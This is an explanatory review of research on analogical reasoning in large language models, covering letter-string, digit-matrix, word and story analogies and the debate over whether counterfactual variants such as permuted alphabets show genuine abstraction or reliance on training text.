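# Analogical reasoning in language models when the task is changed: evidence from counterfactual variants

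## Analogy problems and what a counterfactual variant tests

Analogical reasoning uses one situation as a guide to another that shares its pattern of relations. Psychologists regard it as a central part of human intelligence and measure it with small puzzles. Since 2022 researchers have given the same puzzles to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. The models do as well as people on many of the puzzles. Researchers disagree about whether the models identify the relation in a puzzle or produce an answer that resembles something in their training text. Much of the evidence comes from counterfactual variants, which keep a task's abstract structure but change a convention common in training text, such as the order of the alphabet.

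The usual definition of analogy comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. According to *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), two cases are analogous when the same system of relations holds in both, even if the things related do not resemble each other. The idea goes back to *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), which describes understanding an analogy as mapping knowledge from a familiar case to a new one. The solver lines up the matching relations and pairs objects by the role they play. Gentner calls the familiar case the base. Most work on language models calls it the source and calls the new case the target.

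Four kinds of puzzle recur in the research. A word analogy has the form "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?", and people tend to choose "fox", because a fox is related to a wolf roughly as a donkey is to a horse. A letter-string analogy has the form "abc changes to abd; what does ijk change to?", and nearly everyone answers ijl. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid with one cell missing. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the missing digit is 6. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested OpenAI's model GPT-3 on all four kinds. They devised the digit matrices as a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a long-established reasoning test that uses geometric figures.

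Story analogies are longer. In one, a mule named Julius sees some pears, suspects they are rotten, and wants to get some to find out, but he cannot reach them and is disappointed. The solver then reads two stories about a girl named Cindy in a record store. In the first, Cindy suspects some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but cannot afford them. In the second, she wants the records, cannot afford them, and consoles herself by thinking they are probably boring. Both stories involve the same girl and records, but only the first has the same causal structure as the mule story.

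### Why letter strings, and why they have no single correct answer

Most of the debate over counterfactual variants has used letter-string problems. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell built Copycat, a computer program under development from 1983 that worked only with short strings of letters. In *The Copycat Project* (1995), they explained that they had kept the domain small on purpose. They wanted to study how concepts bend to fit a new situation, and they thought a tiny domain would show this more clearly than a realistic one. They meant the relation "successor of" to stand for any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by", so a string like abc could represent a family or a workplace. The only other basic relation is sameness, but the two together can produce an unlimited variety of structures.

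Hofstadter and Mitchell also excluded the shapes and sounds of letters, the words that letters might spell, and arithmetic. A problem may rely on the fact that u comes right after t, but not on the fact that t comes eleven places after i. They thought such facts were too rare in real analogy-making to be worth modelling. The exclusion of arithmetic matters because some of the variants that researchers later gave language models do require counting places in a list.

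In every Copycat problem, the solver has to "do the same thing" to a new string, but what counts as "the same" is not fixed in advance. Given abc → abd and the target ijk, the most common answer is ijl. A solver could also answer ijd (replace the last letter with d), ijk (replace every c with d, and ijk has no c), or abd (replace the whole string with abd). Hofstadter and Mitchell call these "smart-alecky" answers. Each follows a rule that fits the example, but people seldom give them, and those who do tend not to find them very convincing.

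People give different answers to a slightly harder problem: if aabc changes to aabd, what should ijkk change to? Replacing the last letter with its successor gives ijkl, which seems crude to most people because it breaks up the pair of k's. Treating the pair as a unit gives ijll. Some people notice that the source also has a doubled letter, at the other end. They read the target backwards, matching aa with kk and c with i. The successor then becomes a predecessor, and the answer is hjkk. Hofstadter and Mitchell call these changes "slippages", because "letter" slips into "group of letters" and "rightmost" into "leftmost". Copycat imitates the process with a network of about sixty concepts. The distances between concepts shift as the program works on a problem, and the closer two concepts are, the more easily one can slip into the other.

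Unlike 3 + 4, these problems have no strictly correct answer. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that people generally agree on what to answer, and that this agreement is the only basis for judging an answer. Webb and colleagues used their own intuition to decide which answer to each problem displayed abstract reasoning, and Lewis and Mitchell kept the same key so that they could compare results. A reported accuracy of 60% on letter strings therefore means that the model gave the designers' preferred answer 60% of the time.

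### Six transformations and six added generalizations

Copycat's problems were hand-made. Testing a language model requires hundreds of problems, so Webb and colleagues generated theirs from a scheme with two parts. The first is the transformation, the change that the solver sees in the source.

| Transformation | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Successor (last letter moves one place on) | a b c d → a b c e |
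| Predecessor (first letter moves one place back) | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove a redundant letter | a b b c d → a b c d |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e |

The examples below all use the successor transformation, a b c d → a b c e. In the simplest problems, the target is another ordinary run of letters, such as i j k l, and the solver only has to apply the same change to it. Webb and colleagues call these zero-generalization problems. Other problems add a generalization, an extra difference between source and target that the solver must account for.

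| Added generalization | Target | Natural answer |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to numbers | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 5 |
| Grouping | i i j j k k l l | i i j j k k m m |
| Longer target | i j k l m n o p | i j k l m n o q |
| Reversed order | l k j i | m k j i, or l k j h |
| Interleaved distractor | i x j x k x l x | i x j x k x m x |
| Larger interval | i k m o | i k m q |

The reversed target shows that Hofstadter and Mitchell's point still holds in a more mechanical scheme. A solver can sensibly either keep "successor" and apply it at the other end of the string, or keep the right-hand end and change the successor to a predecessor. In the last row, the target's letters are two places apart (an interval of 2), so "the next one" after o has to be q.

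Any transformation can be combined with any added generalization, and a problem can include up to three generalizations. If a b b c becomes a b c, then 1 1 2 2 3 3 3 3 4 4 should become 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4, which requires both grouping and the step from letters to numbers. Webb and colleagues also wrote some problems whose targets are outside the alphabet, such as a b c → a b d with the target "cold cool warm". Added generalizations matter to the dispute because they make a problem harder in a different way from counterfactual variants. An added generalization requires the solver to extend the relation, whereas a counterfactual variant keeps the relation the same and changes the background knowledge that the solver would normally bring to it.

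### A problem in a permuted alphabet

A permuted alphabet is the ordinary set of letters in a new order, which the solver is told to use. The following one comes from a 2023 commentary by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, used it again in their reply:

first x y l k w b f z t n, then j r q a h v g m, and last u o p d i c s e.

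In this alphabet [x y l k] changes to [x y l w]. What does [j r q a] change to?

The solver first notices that the two source strings differ only in the last letter, which changes from k to w. In the list above, w comes directly after k, although the two letters have no close relation in the ordinary alphabet. The change is therefore the successor transformation, the same one that turns a b c d into a b c e. The target ends in a. The next letter in the list is h, so the answer is [j r q h].

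A solver who finds the successor rule but then applies it to the ordinary alphabet will wrongly answer [j r q b]. One would expect this error from a system that is strongly inclined to use the ordinary alphabet and only weakly follows the instruction. Another wrong answer, [j r q w], doesn't show that error, because it follows from the rule "replace the last letter with w", which fits the example as well as the successor rule does and requires no knowledge of any alphabet. This answer corresponds to ijd in the Copycat problem.

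Sorting problems have a similar ambiguity. If [x k l y w] becomes [x y l k w], the intended rule is to put the letters in the order of the list, so [h r q a j] should become [j r q a h]. But the source also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives [h a q r j]. Webb and colleagues describe such rules as valid but less abstract than the intended ones. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, examined 184 wrong answers from human participants and found that about 39% followed some alternative rule, so a wrong answer is fairly weak evidence that the solver found no relation at all.

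The problem becomes harder if the interval is 2. When [q a h v] changes to [q a h m], the last letter is replaced by the one two places further along the list, so [k w b f] should become [k w b t]. The relation is hardly more abstract, but the solver now has to find letters in an unfamiliar list and count places from them.

### The counterfactual method

The general method, and the use of the word "counterfactual" for it, come from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). The paper tests whether language models' skills carry over when the conventions of a familiar task change, though it does not study analogies. It defines a task as a function f_w from inputs to outputs, where w is the "world", meaning the conventions in force. For example, base 10 and base 9 are two worlds for the task of addition. 14 + 15 is 29 in base 10 but 30 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8, although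 the procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same in both.

Most tests of a model keep a task's conventions fixed, such as base 10 in arithmetic, and vary the input, for example by posing sums that the model has probably not seen. Wu and colleagues varied the conventions. They described the changed convention in the prompt, posed the problem, and compared accuracy with that under the default convention, which most text assumes. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about equally well under both conventions if the sums are about equally hard. If its procedure is tied to base 10, accuracy should fall in other bases.

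A model might also fail because it missed or ignored the instruction that changes the task. To control for this, Wu and colleagues added comprehension checks, which are much simpler than the task but still have different answers in the original and changed versions. For base 9 addition, the model had to name the next whole number, which after 18 is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10. A model that passes this check but gets the sums wrong has at least registered that it should use base 9.

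They ran eleven tasks on four early-2023 models: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, and PaLM-2 from Google. GPT-4 was the strongest. The table gives some of its scores, in percent, when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Default → changed convention | Default | Changed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | base 10 → base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out a program's output | positions count from 0 → from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
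| Logical deduction | plausible premises → implausible ones | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Placing objects by compass direction | usual axes → axes turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | usual set-up → knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Finding a note in a famous melody | C major → other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Completing a triple in the card game SET | usual rule → changed rule for numbers | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

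These results come from 2023 models and don't show what current ones can do, but they are still worth examining as a demonstration of the method. The chess result is perhaps the starkest. Half the openings were legal, so 53.6% accuracy is close to guessing, although the model could say without error where the knights and bishops now stood. The addition result is more mixed. Guessing would get almost no sums right, so 39% accuracy in base 9 means that something carried over. Wu and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their data as a whole, arguing that reasoning and reciting are not exclusive and that a model can do some of each.

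Their comparison of number bases helps to separate familiarity from difficulty. GPT-4 scored 74% in base 16 and 60% in base 8, both of which are common in computing, against 57% in base 11 and 39% in base 9. Base 16 had the highest score of the four even though it needs six digits that base 10 lacks, so unfamiliar digits and longer carrying rules probably don't explain all of the difficulty. Frequency in the training text seems a likelier explanation, at least for this task. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%, which did not close the gap with base 10 but suggests that a better prompt can fix much of the failure.

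### What follows from a drop, and from no drop

Consider a model that does well on ordinary letter strings, and suppose for simplicity that there are only two explanations. Either it abstracts the relation, or it leans on resemblance to its training text. How far a drop on the variant should move an observer towards resemblance depends on a ratio:

P(drop | resemblance) / P(drop | abstraction)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model that relies on resemblance would score lower on the variant nine times in ten, and a model that abstracts would do so only one time in ten. A drop in score then multiplies the odds in favour of resemblance by nine. But if the variant has some other difficulty that would trip up even an abstracting model six times in ten, the same drop multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because it would be less surprising from a model that was reasoning well.

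A drop in performance on a variant counts against abstraction only if the model understood the variant and the variant is no harder in other ways. Comprehension checks address the first condition. For letter strings, Lewis and Mitchell gave the model a permuted alphabet and asked for the letter before or after a given letter. GPT-4 answered at least 93% of these questions correctly in every alphabet they tried. But the check requires only one lookup in the alphabet, whereas the analogy problem requires inferring a rule from one pair of strings and then applying it to another. A model may manage each step alone but fail when it has to combine them, and it is not obvious whether that should count as a failure of analogy.

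It is harder to ensure that the variant is as difficult as the original task. Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective way to measure this. One can argue that base 11 is harder than base 10 because it has an extra digit, or that base 9 is harder because its sums have more digits on average. Changing the key of a melody can also add a step, because a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first recall it in the familiar key and then transpose it.

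If people in a control experiment do as well on the variant as on the original, the variant cannot be much harder in itself, at least for people. Wu and colleagues offered only the hypothesis that people can adapt to changed conventions if they have enough time. Lewis and Mitchell gave their letter-string problems to human participants, whose accuracy on the simplest problems stayed roughly level across the different alphabets, which rules out the objection that permuted alphabets are simply confusing.

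A human control group does not rule out every objection, because people and models may find different things hard. Finding a letter in a printed list and moving two places along is trivial for a literate adult but was not for the language models of 2023 and 2024. Webb and colleagues argue that the drop on permuted alphabets reflects this weakness in counting. Counting would then be an auxiliary demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists face the same problem with young children, who may fail a reasoning task because the instructions overload their memory. Testing adults would not reveal a demand that is hard only for the model, so an experimenter has to reduce that demand and see whether the model's performance recovers.

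A score that does not drop is informative only if the variant is new to the model. If the variant was already in the training text, a model that relies on resemblance would do well on it too, and the good score would favour neither explanation. Wu and colleagues claimed only that their variants were less common than the defaults (rotated drawings, for example, surely exist online), and they note that the true gap could be larger than the one they measured.

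They also worry that in some tasks a model could take a shortcut by translating the variant into the familiar version, solving that, and translating the answer back. Letter-string problems allow this too. The letters j r q a occupy places 11 to 14 of the permuted alphabet, so they correspond to k l m n in the ordinary one. Replacing the last letter with its successor gives k l m o, which translates back to j r q h because h is the fifteenth letter of the permuted alphabet. It is debatable whether this is cheating, since a solver who works out that correspondence has mapped a system of relations from one set of elements to another, which is more or less what Gentner means by analogy.

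GPT-4 may have seen Hodel and West's problems in training. The problems had been public for some months by early 2024, and the version of GPT-4 that Webb and colleagues used had training data running to December 2023. To test this possibility, Webb and colleagues wrote new problems with a new alphabet, beginning n h v b o p, and gave them to a version of GPT-4 that could also run code. Accuracy was nearly the same as on the published set, so prior exposure to those problems is unlikely to explain the score.

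## The case that analogical reasoning emerged in large models

Webb and colleagues argue that a language model can acquire a general ability to reason by analogy from learning to predict text. They call the ability "emergent" because nobody trained the model on analogy problems. Their study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, tested GPT-3 on four quite different kinds of puzzle, and it did about as well as college students on most of them. Some of the puzzles were new, and the model tended to do worse on the same ones as the students did. A single ability to pick out relations would explain all these results, whereas a sceptic who attributes them to resemblance to the training text has to find a different source of resemblance for each kind of puzzle.

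This is one side's position, and its original evidence comes from models of 2022 and 2023, mainly text-davinci-003, which was then the newest version of GPT-3. The position covers only analogical reasoning. In their later reply to critics, Webb and colleagues accept that models may depend on "approximate retrieval" of training text in other kinds of reasoning, such as logic.

### How the digit matrices work

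Other researchers had worked out which rules generate the figures in Raven's matrices. Webb and colleagues wrote a program that applies the same rules to digits. Three of the rules concern how a digit changes across a row or down a column.

| Rule | First row | Second row | Third row | Missing digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: the same digit repeats | 5 1 9 | 5 1 9 | 5 1 ? | 9 |
| Distribution of three: the same three digits recur in a different order | 6 2 4 | 2 4 6 | 4 6 ? | 2 |
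| Progression: digits rise or fall by 1 or 2 | 3 5 7 | 1 3 5 | 5 7 ? | 9 |

To combine rules, the program puts several digits in each cell and assigns one rule to each position. Here is a problem with two rules:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 7 | 4 2 | 1 8 |
| 4 2 | 6 8 | 3 7 |
| 6 8 | 8 7 | ? |

The left-hand digits follow a progression down the columns. The first column has 2, 4, 6 and the second has 4, 6, 8, so the third must be 1, 3, 5. The right-hand digits follow a distribution of three. The first row has 7, 2, 8 and the second has 2, 8, 7, so the third row, which already has 8 and 7, is missing a 2. The missing cell is therefore 5 2. The solver has to discover both rules and realize that the two positions should be read separately.

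Each cell in a logic problem is a set of digits. Under the OR rule, one column or row contains every digit found in either of the other two. Under AND it contains only the digits that both have, and under XOR only those that appear in exactly one of them. For example, if the first two cells of a row are 6 4 and 6 1, an XOR rule puts 4 1 in the third, because both cells contain 6. Some logic problems keep matching digits in the same position in every cell, while others scramble their positions, which makes the rule harder to see.

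### GPT-3 and the students on the matrices

GPT-3 received each matrix as text with no instructions, ending in an open bracket where the missing cell began. Webb and colleagues took whatever the model wrote before closing the bracket as its answer. The digits had to be correct and in the right order, except in logic problems, where any order was accepted. Forty undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) each attempted 32 problems after reading instructions and seeing one easy example, and the best student solved them all. Ober's announcement of the study for the university, *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, reports that GPT-3 solved 80% of the problems and the students just under 60%.

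The study mostly compares GPT-3 with people using odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. GPT-3's odds on the matrices were 1.88 times the students' (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.91). If a student solves 60% of some type of matrix, the student's odds are 1.5 and GPT-3's would be about 2.8, which is an accuracy of 74%. When the task was to pick from eight possible answers, the ratio rose to 6.27.

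The size of GPT-3's lead depends on which people it is compared with. Lewis and Mitchell gave unaltered matrices to paid online participants, who averaged 71.5%, well above the UCLA students. GPT-4 scored 81.0% on the same task, a lead of about ten points instead of twenty.

Webb and colleagues also looked at what made a matrix hard. People have more trouble with relations between items than with features of single items, and more trouble as the number of different relations grows. They do better when matching elements line up. GPT-3 showed all of these effects. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the feature lowered the odds of a correct answer.

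| Feature of the problem | Students | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| A two-rule problem includes a progression | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| A three-rule problem has one more distinct rule | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Digits in a logic problem are out of line | 0.52 | 0.06 |

Each feature in the table hurt both GPT-3's and the students' performance, but the effect on GPT-3 was much larger. Part of that difference may be statistical, because pooling students of very different ability tends to move their ratios towards 1. Across all 32 types of problem, GPT-3's accuracy correlated with the students' at 0.39, so the students' results account for only about 15% of the variation in GPT-3's. The match is not close, but it is closer than one would expect from two unrelated ways of solving the problems.

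In a second experiment, 47 other students and GPT-3 worked through the matrices from easiest to hardest. In this order, both lost very little accuracy on problems with up to five rules. But the order also made both do worse on progression problems that came right after distribution-of-three problems, probably because they kept applying the previous rule.

### Letter strings

For the letter strings, Webb and colleagues tested 57 UCLA undergraduates on 28 problems each, with zero to three added generalizations. They tested GPT-3 on 300 problems at each level, after the line "Let's try to complete the pattern". GPT-3's odds of giving the preferred answer were 1.76 times the students', mostly because it did better on the simplest problems. Each added generalization multiplied the odds by 0.51 for GPT-3 and by 0.66 for the students. The same problems tended to be hard for both, more so than on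 the matrices, with a correlation of 0.7 across 41 combinations of transformation and generalization.

GPT-3 did worse without the opening line and when the problem was written as an ordinary sentence ("If a b c d changes to a b c e, then..."), though its accuracy stayed within one standard deviation of the students' average. Still, the relation in a letter string is the same with or without brackets, so a solver that had fully grasped it should not need a particular layout.

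The evidence that GPT-3 outperformed people is weaker than the evidence that it roughly matched them. Lewis and Mitchell got similar results from GPT-3 on the original problems, but their online participants did better than the UCLA students in the original study on the simplest problems, where GPT-3 had outperformed the students. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored slightly below GPT-3.

### Could GPT-3 have recalled the answers?

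The critics Hodel and West suggested that GPT-3's training data might have included similar problems from the internet. Webb and colleagues replied that they had designed their digit matrices from scratch. No one had published a digit matrix before their study, and as far as they knew the format was new. They added that the matrices are already something of a counterfactual test, because they rearrange the digits 1 to 9, the most familiar number sequence.

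They make the same argument about a set of problems that carry a change from letters over to real-world concepts, such as:

p q r : p q s :: cold cool warm : ?

The next step up from "warm" is "hot", so the answer is "cold cool hot". Other problems used the sequences "love, like, dislike, hate", "jack, queen, king, ace", "penny, nickel, dime, quarter" and "second, minute, hour, day". GPT-3 did well on these problems overall, though its performance varied more across the transformations. A web page might well list temperatures or playing cards in order, but is very unlikely to pair them with an altered string of letters. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had a notion of "successor" abstract enough to cover both alphabets and temperatures.

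The argument seems to me decisive against strict recall, because GPT-3 cannot have memorized answers to problems that did not exist. It does not rule out a looser dependence on the training text, where the orders that the problems rely on (the alphabet, counting, temperature) are extremely common. The digit matrices are only a partial exception, since distribution-of-three problems do not use numerical order but progressions use the ordinary order of counting. However, GPT-3 did especially poorly on progressions, which would be surprising if it had solved the matrices mainly by continuing familiar number sequences.

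The case is weaker for the older materials. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first half of a word analogy or part of a story, asked it to continue, and found no signs of memorization. But some of these materials could be downloaded in a supplement to a published article, and a model's failure to recite a text doesn't prove that the text was absent from its training data.

### Word analogies

Webb and colleagues used four existing sets of word analogies: UCLA's Verbal Analogy Test, one set from the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Georgia Nigro, one from the SAT (the American college entrance exam), and one from the psychologist Lara Jones and colleagues.

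| Set | Problems | Options | People compared | GPT-3's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Verbal Analogy Test | 80 | 2 | 57 | As good or better |
| Sternberg and Nigro | 200 | 2 | 20 | As good or better |
| SAT | 374 | 5 | Estimated high-school average | Better |
| Jones and colleagues | 120 | 2 | 241 | In the same range, slightly lower |

A typical problem is "love is to hate as rich is to what?", with the options "poor" and "wealthy". The researchers calculated the probability GPT-3 assigned to each option as a continuation and counted the more probable one as its answer. They then left the problem and that answer in the prompt for the next problem, since people also remember the problems they have just done.

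In the set from Jones and colleagues, both people and GPT-3 did worse when the two pairs of words came from distant areas of meaning. Webb and colleagues take this as another human-like trait, but a system that relied on word association would show it too. Lewis and Mitchell left word analogies out of their tests because they think these problems are easy for language models. The lists of numbers a model uses to represent words already capture many of these relations. The word analogies are therefore probably the weakest evidence of the four.

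GPT-3's success on four kinds of analogy task may not reflect a single ability. Webb and colleagues note that people who are good at one kind of analogy tend to be good at others, and infer that success on digit matrices is evidence of the core abilities behind analogy in general. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind objects that psychological tests for humans depend on many assumptions that may not hold for language models. The assumption that skill at one kind of analogy goes with skill at others failed for one model in Webb and colleagues' own study. An earlier version of GPT-3 with extra training on computer code did well on matrices and letter strings but hardly better than chance on word analogies. Webb and colleagues later argued that a model's failure at counting is not a failure at analogy, since there is no particular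 reason to expect mental processes that go together in people to go together in machines. For the same reason, a model's success on one kind of analogy need not indicate a general ability.

### Story analogies

The stories came from an experiment that Gentner and two colleagues published in 1993. In one source story, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. In a near analogy, the characters are similar, and an eagle gives tail feathers to a sportsman. In a far analogy, the same plot involves countries. Zerdia is attacked by a neighbour whose missiles are badly aimed, offers to sell the neighbour its computers, and receives a promise of peace. As with the mule and the pears, each correct story is paired with an incorrect one that has a different causal structure. Here,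 the incorrect story puts the gift or sale first, and the attack happens anyway.

Fifty-four UCLA undergraduates judged which of two stories was the better analogy to each of 18 source stories. GPT-3 made 72 such comparisons, 36 with near analogies and 36 with far ones. It did clearly worse than the students, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge. Their reported significance levels correspond to 27 of 36 correct on near analogies (75%) and 24 of 36 on far ones (67%). With so few comparisons, the far result was not reliably better than guessing. Inani, Kabra and colleagues, in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), put the students' accuracy on far analogies at 85%.

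In an early test, GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on near analogies and 75% on far ones, and Webb and colleagues predicted that larger models would become more sensitive to causal relations. Inani and colleagues later tested newer models on the far analogies. GPT-4o scored 82% and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models scored 85%, about the same as the students, while the smaller versions of both models scored 70% or less. So the prediction held for these stories. However, the stories had been public for longer by then, and other researchers have found that models' scores depend on the wording and order of the answers.

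### Using an analogy to solve a problem

Recognizing an analogy is easier than using one. In a classic problem, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue in their path. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Few people think of it unaided, but more do after reading about a general who sends small groups of soldiers down different roads to a fortress because a large force would set off mines.

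Without the general's story, GPT-3 proposed placing a radioactive source in or near the tumour, which is a real treatment but not the intended answer. With the story, it proposed the converging rays and correctly matched the general to the doctor and the army to the rays. When Webb and colleagues added two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 failed to give this solution until it received a hint that one of the stories might help. People behave in much the same way. But these were single conversations with no accuracy figures, and GPT-3 could name the year and journal of the original experiment, though it also succeeded with less well-known stories about repairing a lightbulb.

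GPT-3 did poorly on a problem with physical objects. The solver has a bowl of gumballs within reach and an empty bowl out of reach, and must move the gumballs into the empty bowl using items such as a walking cane, a sheet of posterboard, a cardboard tube and string. Children often find a solution after hearing a story about a genie with a similar problem. If the genie uses a magic staff to pull a distant bottle closer, they tend to use the cane to pull the empty bowl closer. GPT-3 suggested cutting the tube in half, making a rope out of posterboard and pulling the gumballs through with the cane. It did better after a story in which the genie rolls up a magic carpet to use as a bridge, proposing to roll the posterboard into a tube, though with some unnecessary steps.

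Webb and colleagues blame GPT-3's poor grasp of the physical world, since the model could identify which parts of the story corresponded to which parts of the problem. This explanation is plausible but fits the staff story less well. GPT-3 matched the bowls and the gumballs correctly but did not match the staff to the cane alone, the correspondence it most needed. Webb and colleagues later explain failures on permuted alphabets in a similar way, blaming counting rather than physical reasoning.

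Webb, Holyoak and Lu concede other limits. GPT-3 had no lasting memory of particular events to search for a useful comparison, and when its prompt no longer included the general's story, it went back to its first answer. It was also trained on far more text than any person could read. Because people wrote that text and filled it with analogies, they call the model's ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence". They think it may still come close to human reasoning by a very different route.

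### A replication with an open model

De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the four parts of the study in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weights model that anyone can download. OpenAI has withdrawn the version of GPT-3 used in the original study, so nobody can rerun those tests exactly. They kept the original matrices and letter strings but added more stories, because the original 18 were too few for the statistical power they wanted.

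The reported effects on matrices and stories were in the same direction and again statistically significant. Mixtral did not beat the human baseline on letter strings, so that advantage did not replicate. This doesn't show that the original letter-string result was wrong, because the model was different. But together with the stronger human scores that Lewis and Mitchell obtained, it suggests that the original advantage was specific to one model and one group of students. The matrix result looks more robust, since it has now appeared in several models.

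### Learning from examples as a form of analogy

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Given "sea → mer, dog → chien, house →", a capable model will answer "maison" without being told to translate into French. Webb and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may depend on analogy, or more generally on schema induction, which means forming an abstract pattern from particular cases. Solving "abc changes to abd; what does ijk change to?" also requires finding a relation in an example and applying it to a new case. If Webb and colleagues are right, analogy is part of what makes language models adaptable, and it would be odd if the models could not reason by analogy.

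They cite evidence that in-context learning depends on mechanisms that compare the present text with earlier text and use what they find to predict what comes next. Webb and colleagues had already noted that transformers, the type of network behind these models, are built around comparing similarity, which is also central to theories of human analogy. A transformer also separates the information it uses to find a match from the information it retrieves. They compare this to how a person can keep a role, such as "the last item", apart from whatever fills it.

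So far this is a hypothesis, and a sceptic could point out that a mechanism that compares patterns by similarity might respond to shared relations or merely to shared surface features. The architecture also does not guarantee the ability. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on artificial tasks in which analogical reasoning did emerge, but whether it did depended heavily on the training data, optimization method and model size.

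## The case that the ability is brittle, from changed alphabets

The critics of Webb and colleagues predict that a solver that understands the relation "next in the list" will do about as well on a new list, whereas one that relies on similarity to its training text will do much worse. Lewis and Mitchell call a model brittle when its score falls after such a change. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Study*, a news item about their work, Lewis says of puzzles in made-up alphabets, "You need general reasoning abilities to solve these problems." Their claim is about how far the ability extends, and they accept that models "may have some capability for abstract reasoning".

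Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, think nobody can claim zero-shot reasoning without showing that the problems, and variations on them, are absent from the training data. Webb and colleagues had conceded during peer review that GPT-3's training data might have included other letter-string problems, because some web pages discuss them. Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for an example of a Copycat problem, and it gave them some. They call this only circumstantial evidence, because ChatGPT was trained on more text than GPT-3.

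They also suggest another reason why GPT-3 and the students both did worse as problems became more complex. People probably publish fewer solutions to problems they find hard, so a model that learns from published text has fewer examples to learn from. This is plausible for letter strings but explains less about the digit matrices, which were new.

### One new alphabet and a wider interval

Hodel and West changed the original letter strings in two ways. They used the permuted alphabet that begins x y l k w b, and they widened the interval to 2. In extension, successor and predecessor problems, only the letter that changes moves two places, so a b c d becomes a b c f, and i j k l should become i j k n. In the other three problem types, the whole string uses every second letter, so a c e g o becomes a c e g i. The source and target have the same interval, so the solver doesn't need the extra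 step required in Webb and colleagues' "larger interval" problems. The wider interval was meant to rule out the possibility that GPT-3 was only continuing the alphabet in its usual order.

GPT-3 received 50 problems of each kind and could reply with at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words). For comparison, 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington each attempted 18 problems: six originals, six with the wider interval, and six with both changes.

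With both changes, GPT-3 gave the preferred answer less than 10% of the time on four of the six transformations: extending, successor, predecessor and fixing a sequence. It stayed near its original accuracy only on removing a redundant letter and sorting. The students scored about the same on all three sets. Taylor Webb, who saw the GPT-3 results before the students took part, had expected the changed problems to be much harder for people too, but the students' scores are clear evidence against that.

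Hodel and West explain the two exceptions by noting that the solver only has to delete or rearrange existing letters. This explanation fits the redundant letter better than it fits sorting, because two identical adjacent letters stand out in any alphabet. To turn j t q h g into t j q h g, a solver has to know that t comes before j in the new list, so whatever success GPT-3 had at sorting suggests that it made some use of the list.

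The study separates the two changes imperfectly. GPT-3's accuracy also fell when the interval widened in the ordinary alphabet, on everything except removing a redundant letter, and an unfamiliar alphabet cannot explain that drop. The unusual sequences may contribute, since "a b c f" is rare in text, but finding the letter two places along also takes an extra step. Webb and colleagues blame such steps, and counting in particular, for the failures on permuted alphabets.

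To check that GPT-3 could handle the new alphabet, Hodel and West also tested it on that alphabet with the interval left at 1. GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on everything except predecessor problems, which they counted as a pass. This standard is low, since a model that keeps 30% has lost most of its accuracy before the interval changes. The check also used the analogy problems themselves, while Wu and colleagues used simpler tasks for their comprehension checks.

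Hodel and West use the students' higher scores only to confirm that the changed problems are fair, not as evidence against GPT-3. They argue that adults would outscore children on these puzzles, and nobody would conclude that children cannot reason about new problems. The relevant evidence is therefore the fall in GPT-3's own score. They attribute that fall to the training data, but their experiment doesn't establish the cause, because they tested only one model on one permuted alphabet and made a second change at the same time.

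### Alphabets with two to twenty letters moved

Lewis and Mitchell made 28 altered alphabets, seven each with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved. If b and u trade places, for example, the alphabet begins a u c d e, and the successor transformation turns a u c d into a u c e. They also made symbol alphabets, ordered lists of 10 or 15 non-letter signs. The interval stayed at 1 unless the problem included a larger interval as an added generalization, so their simplest problems isolate the effect of the alphabet better than Hodel and West's do.

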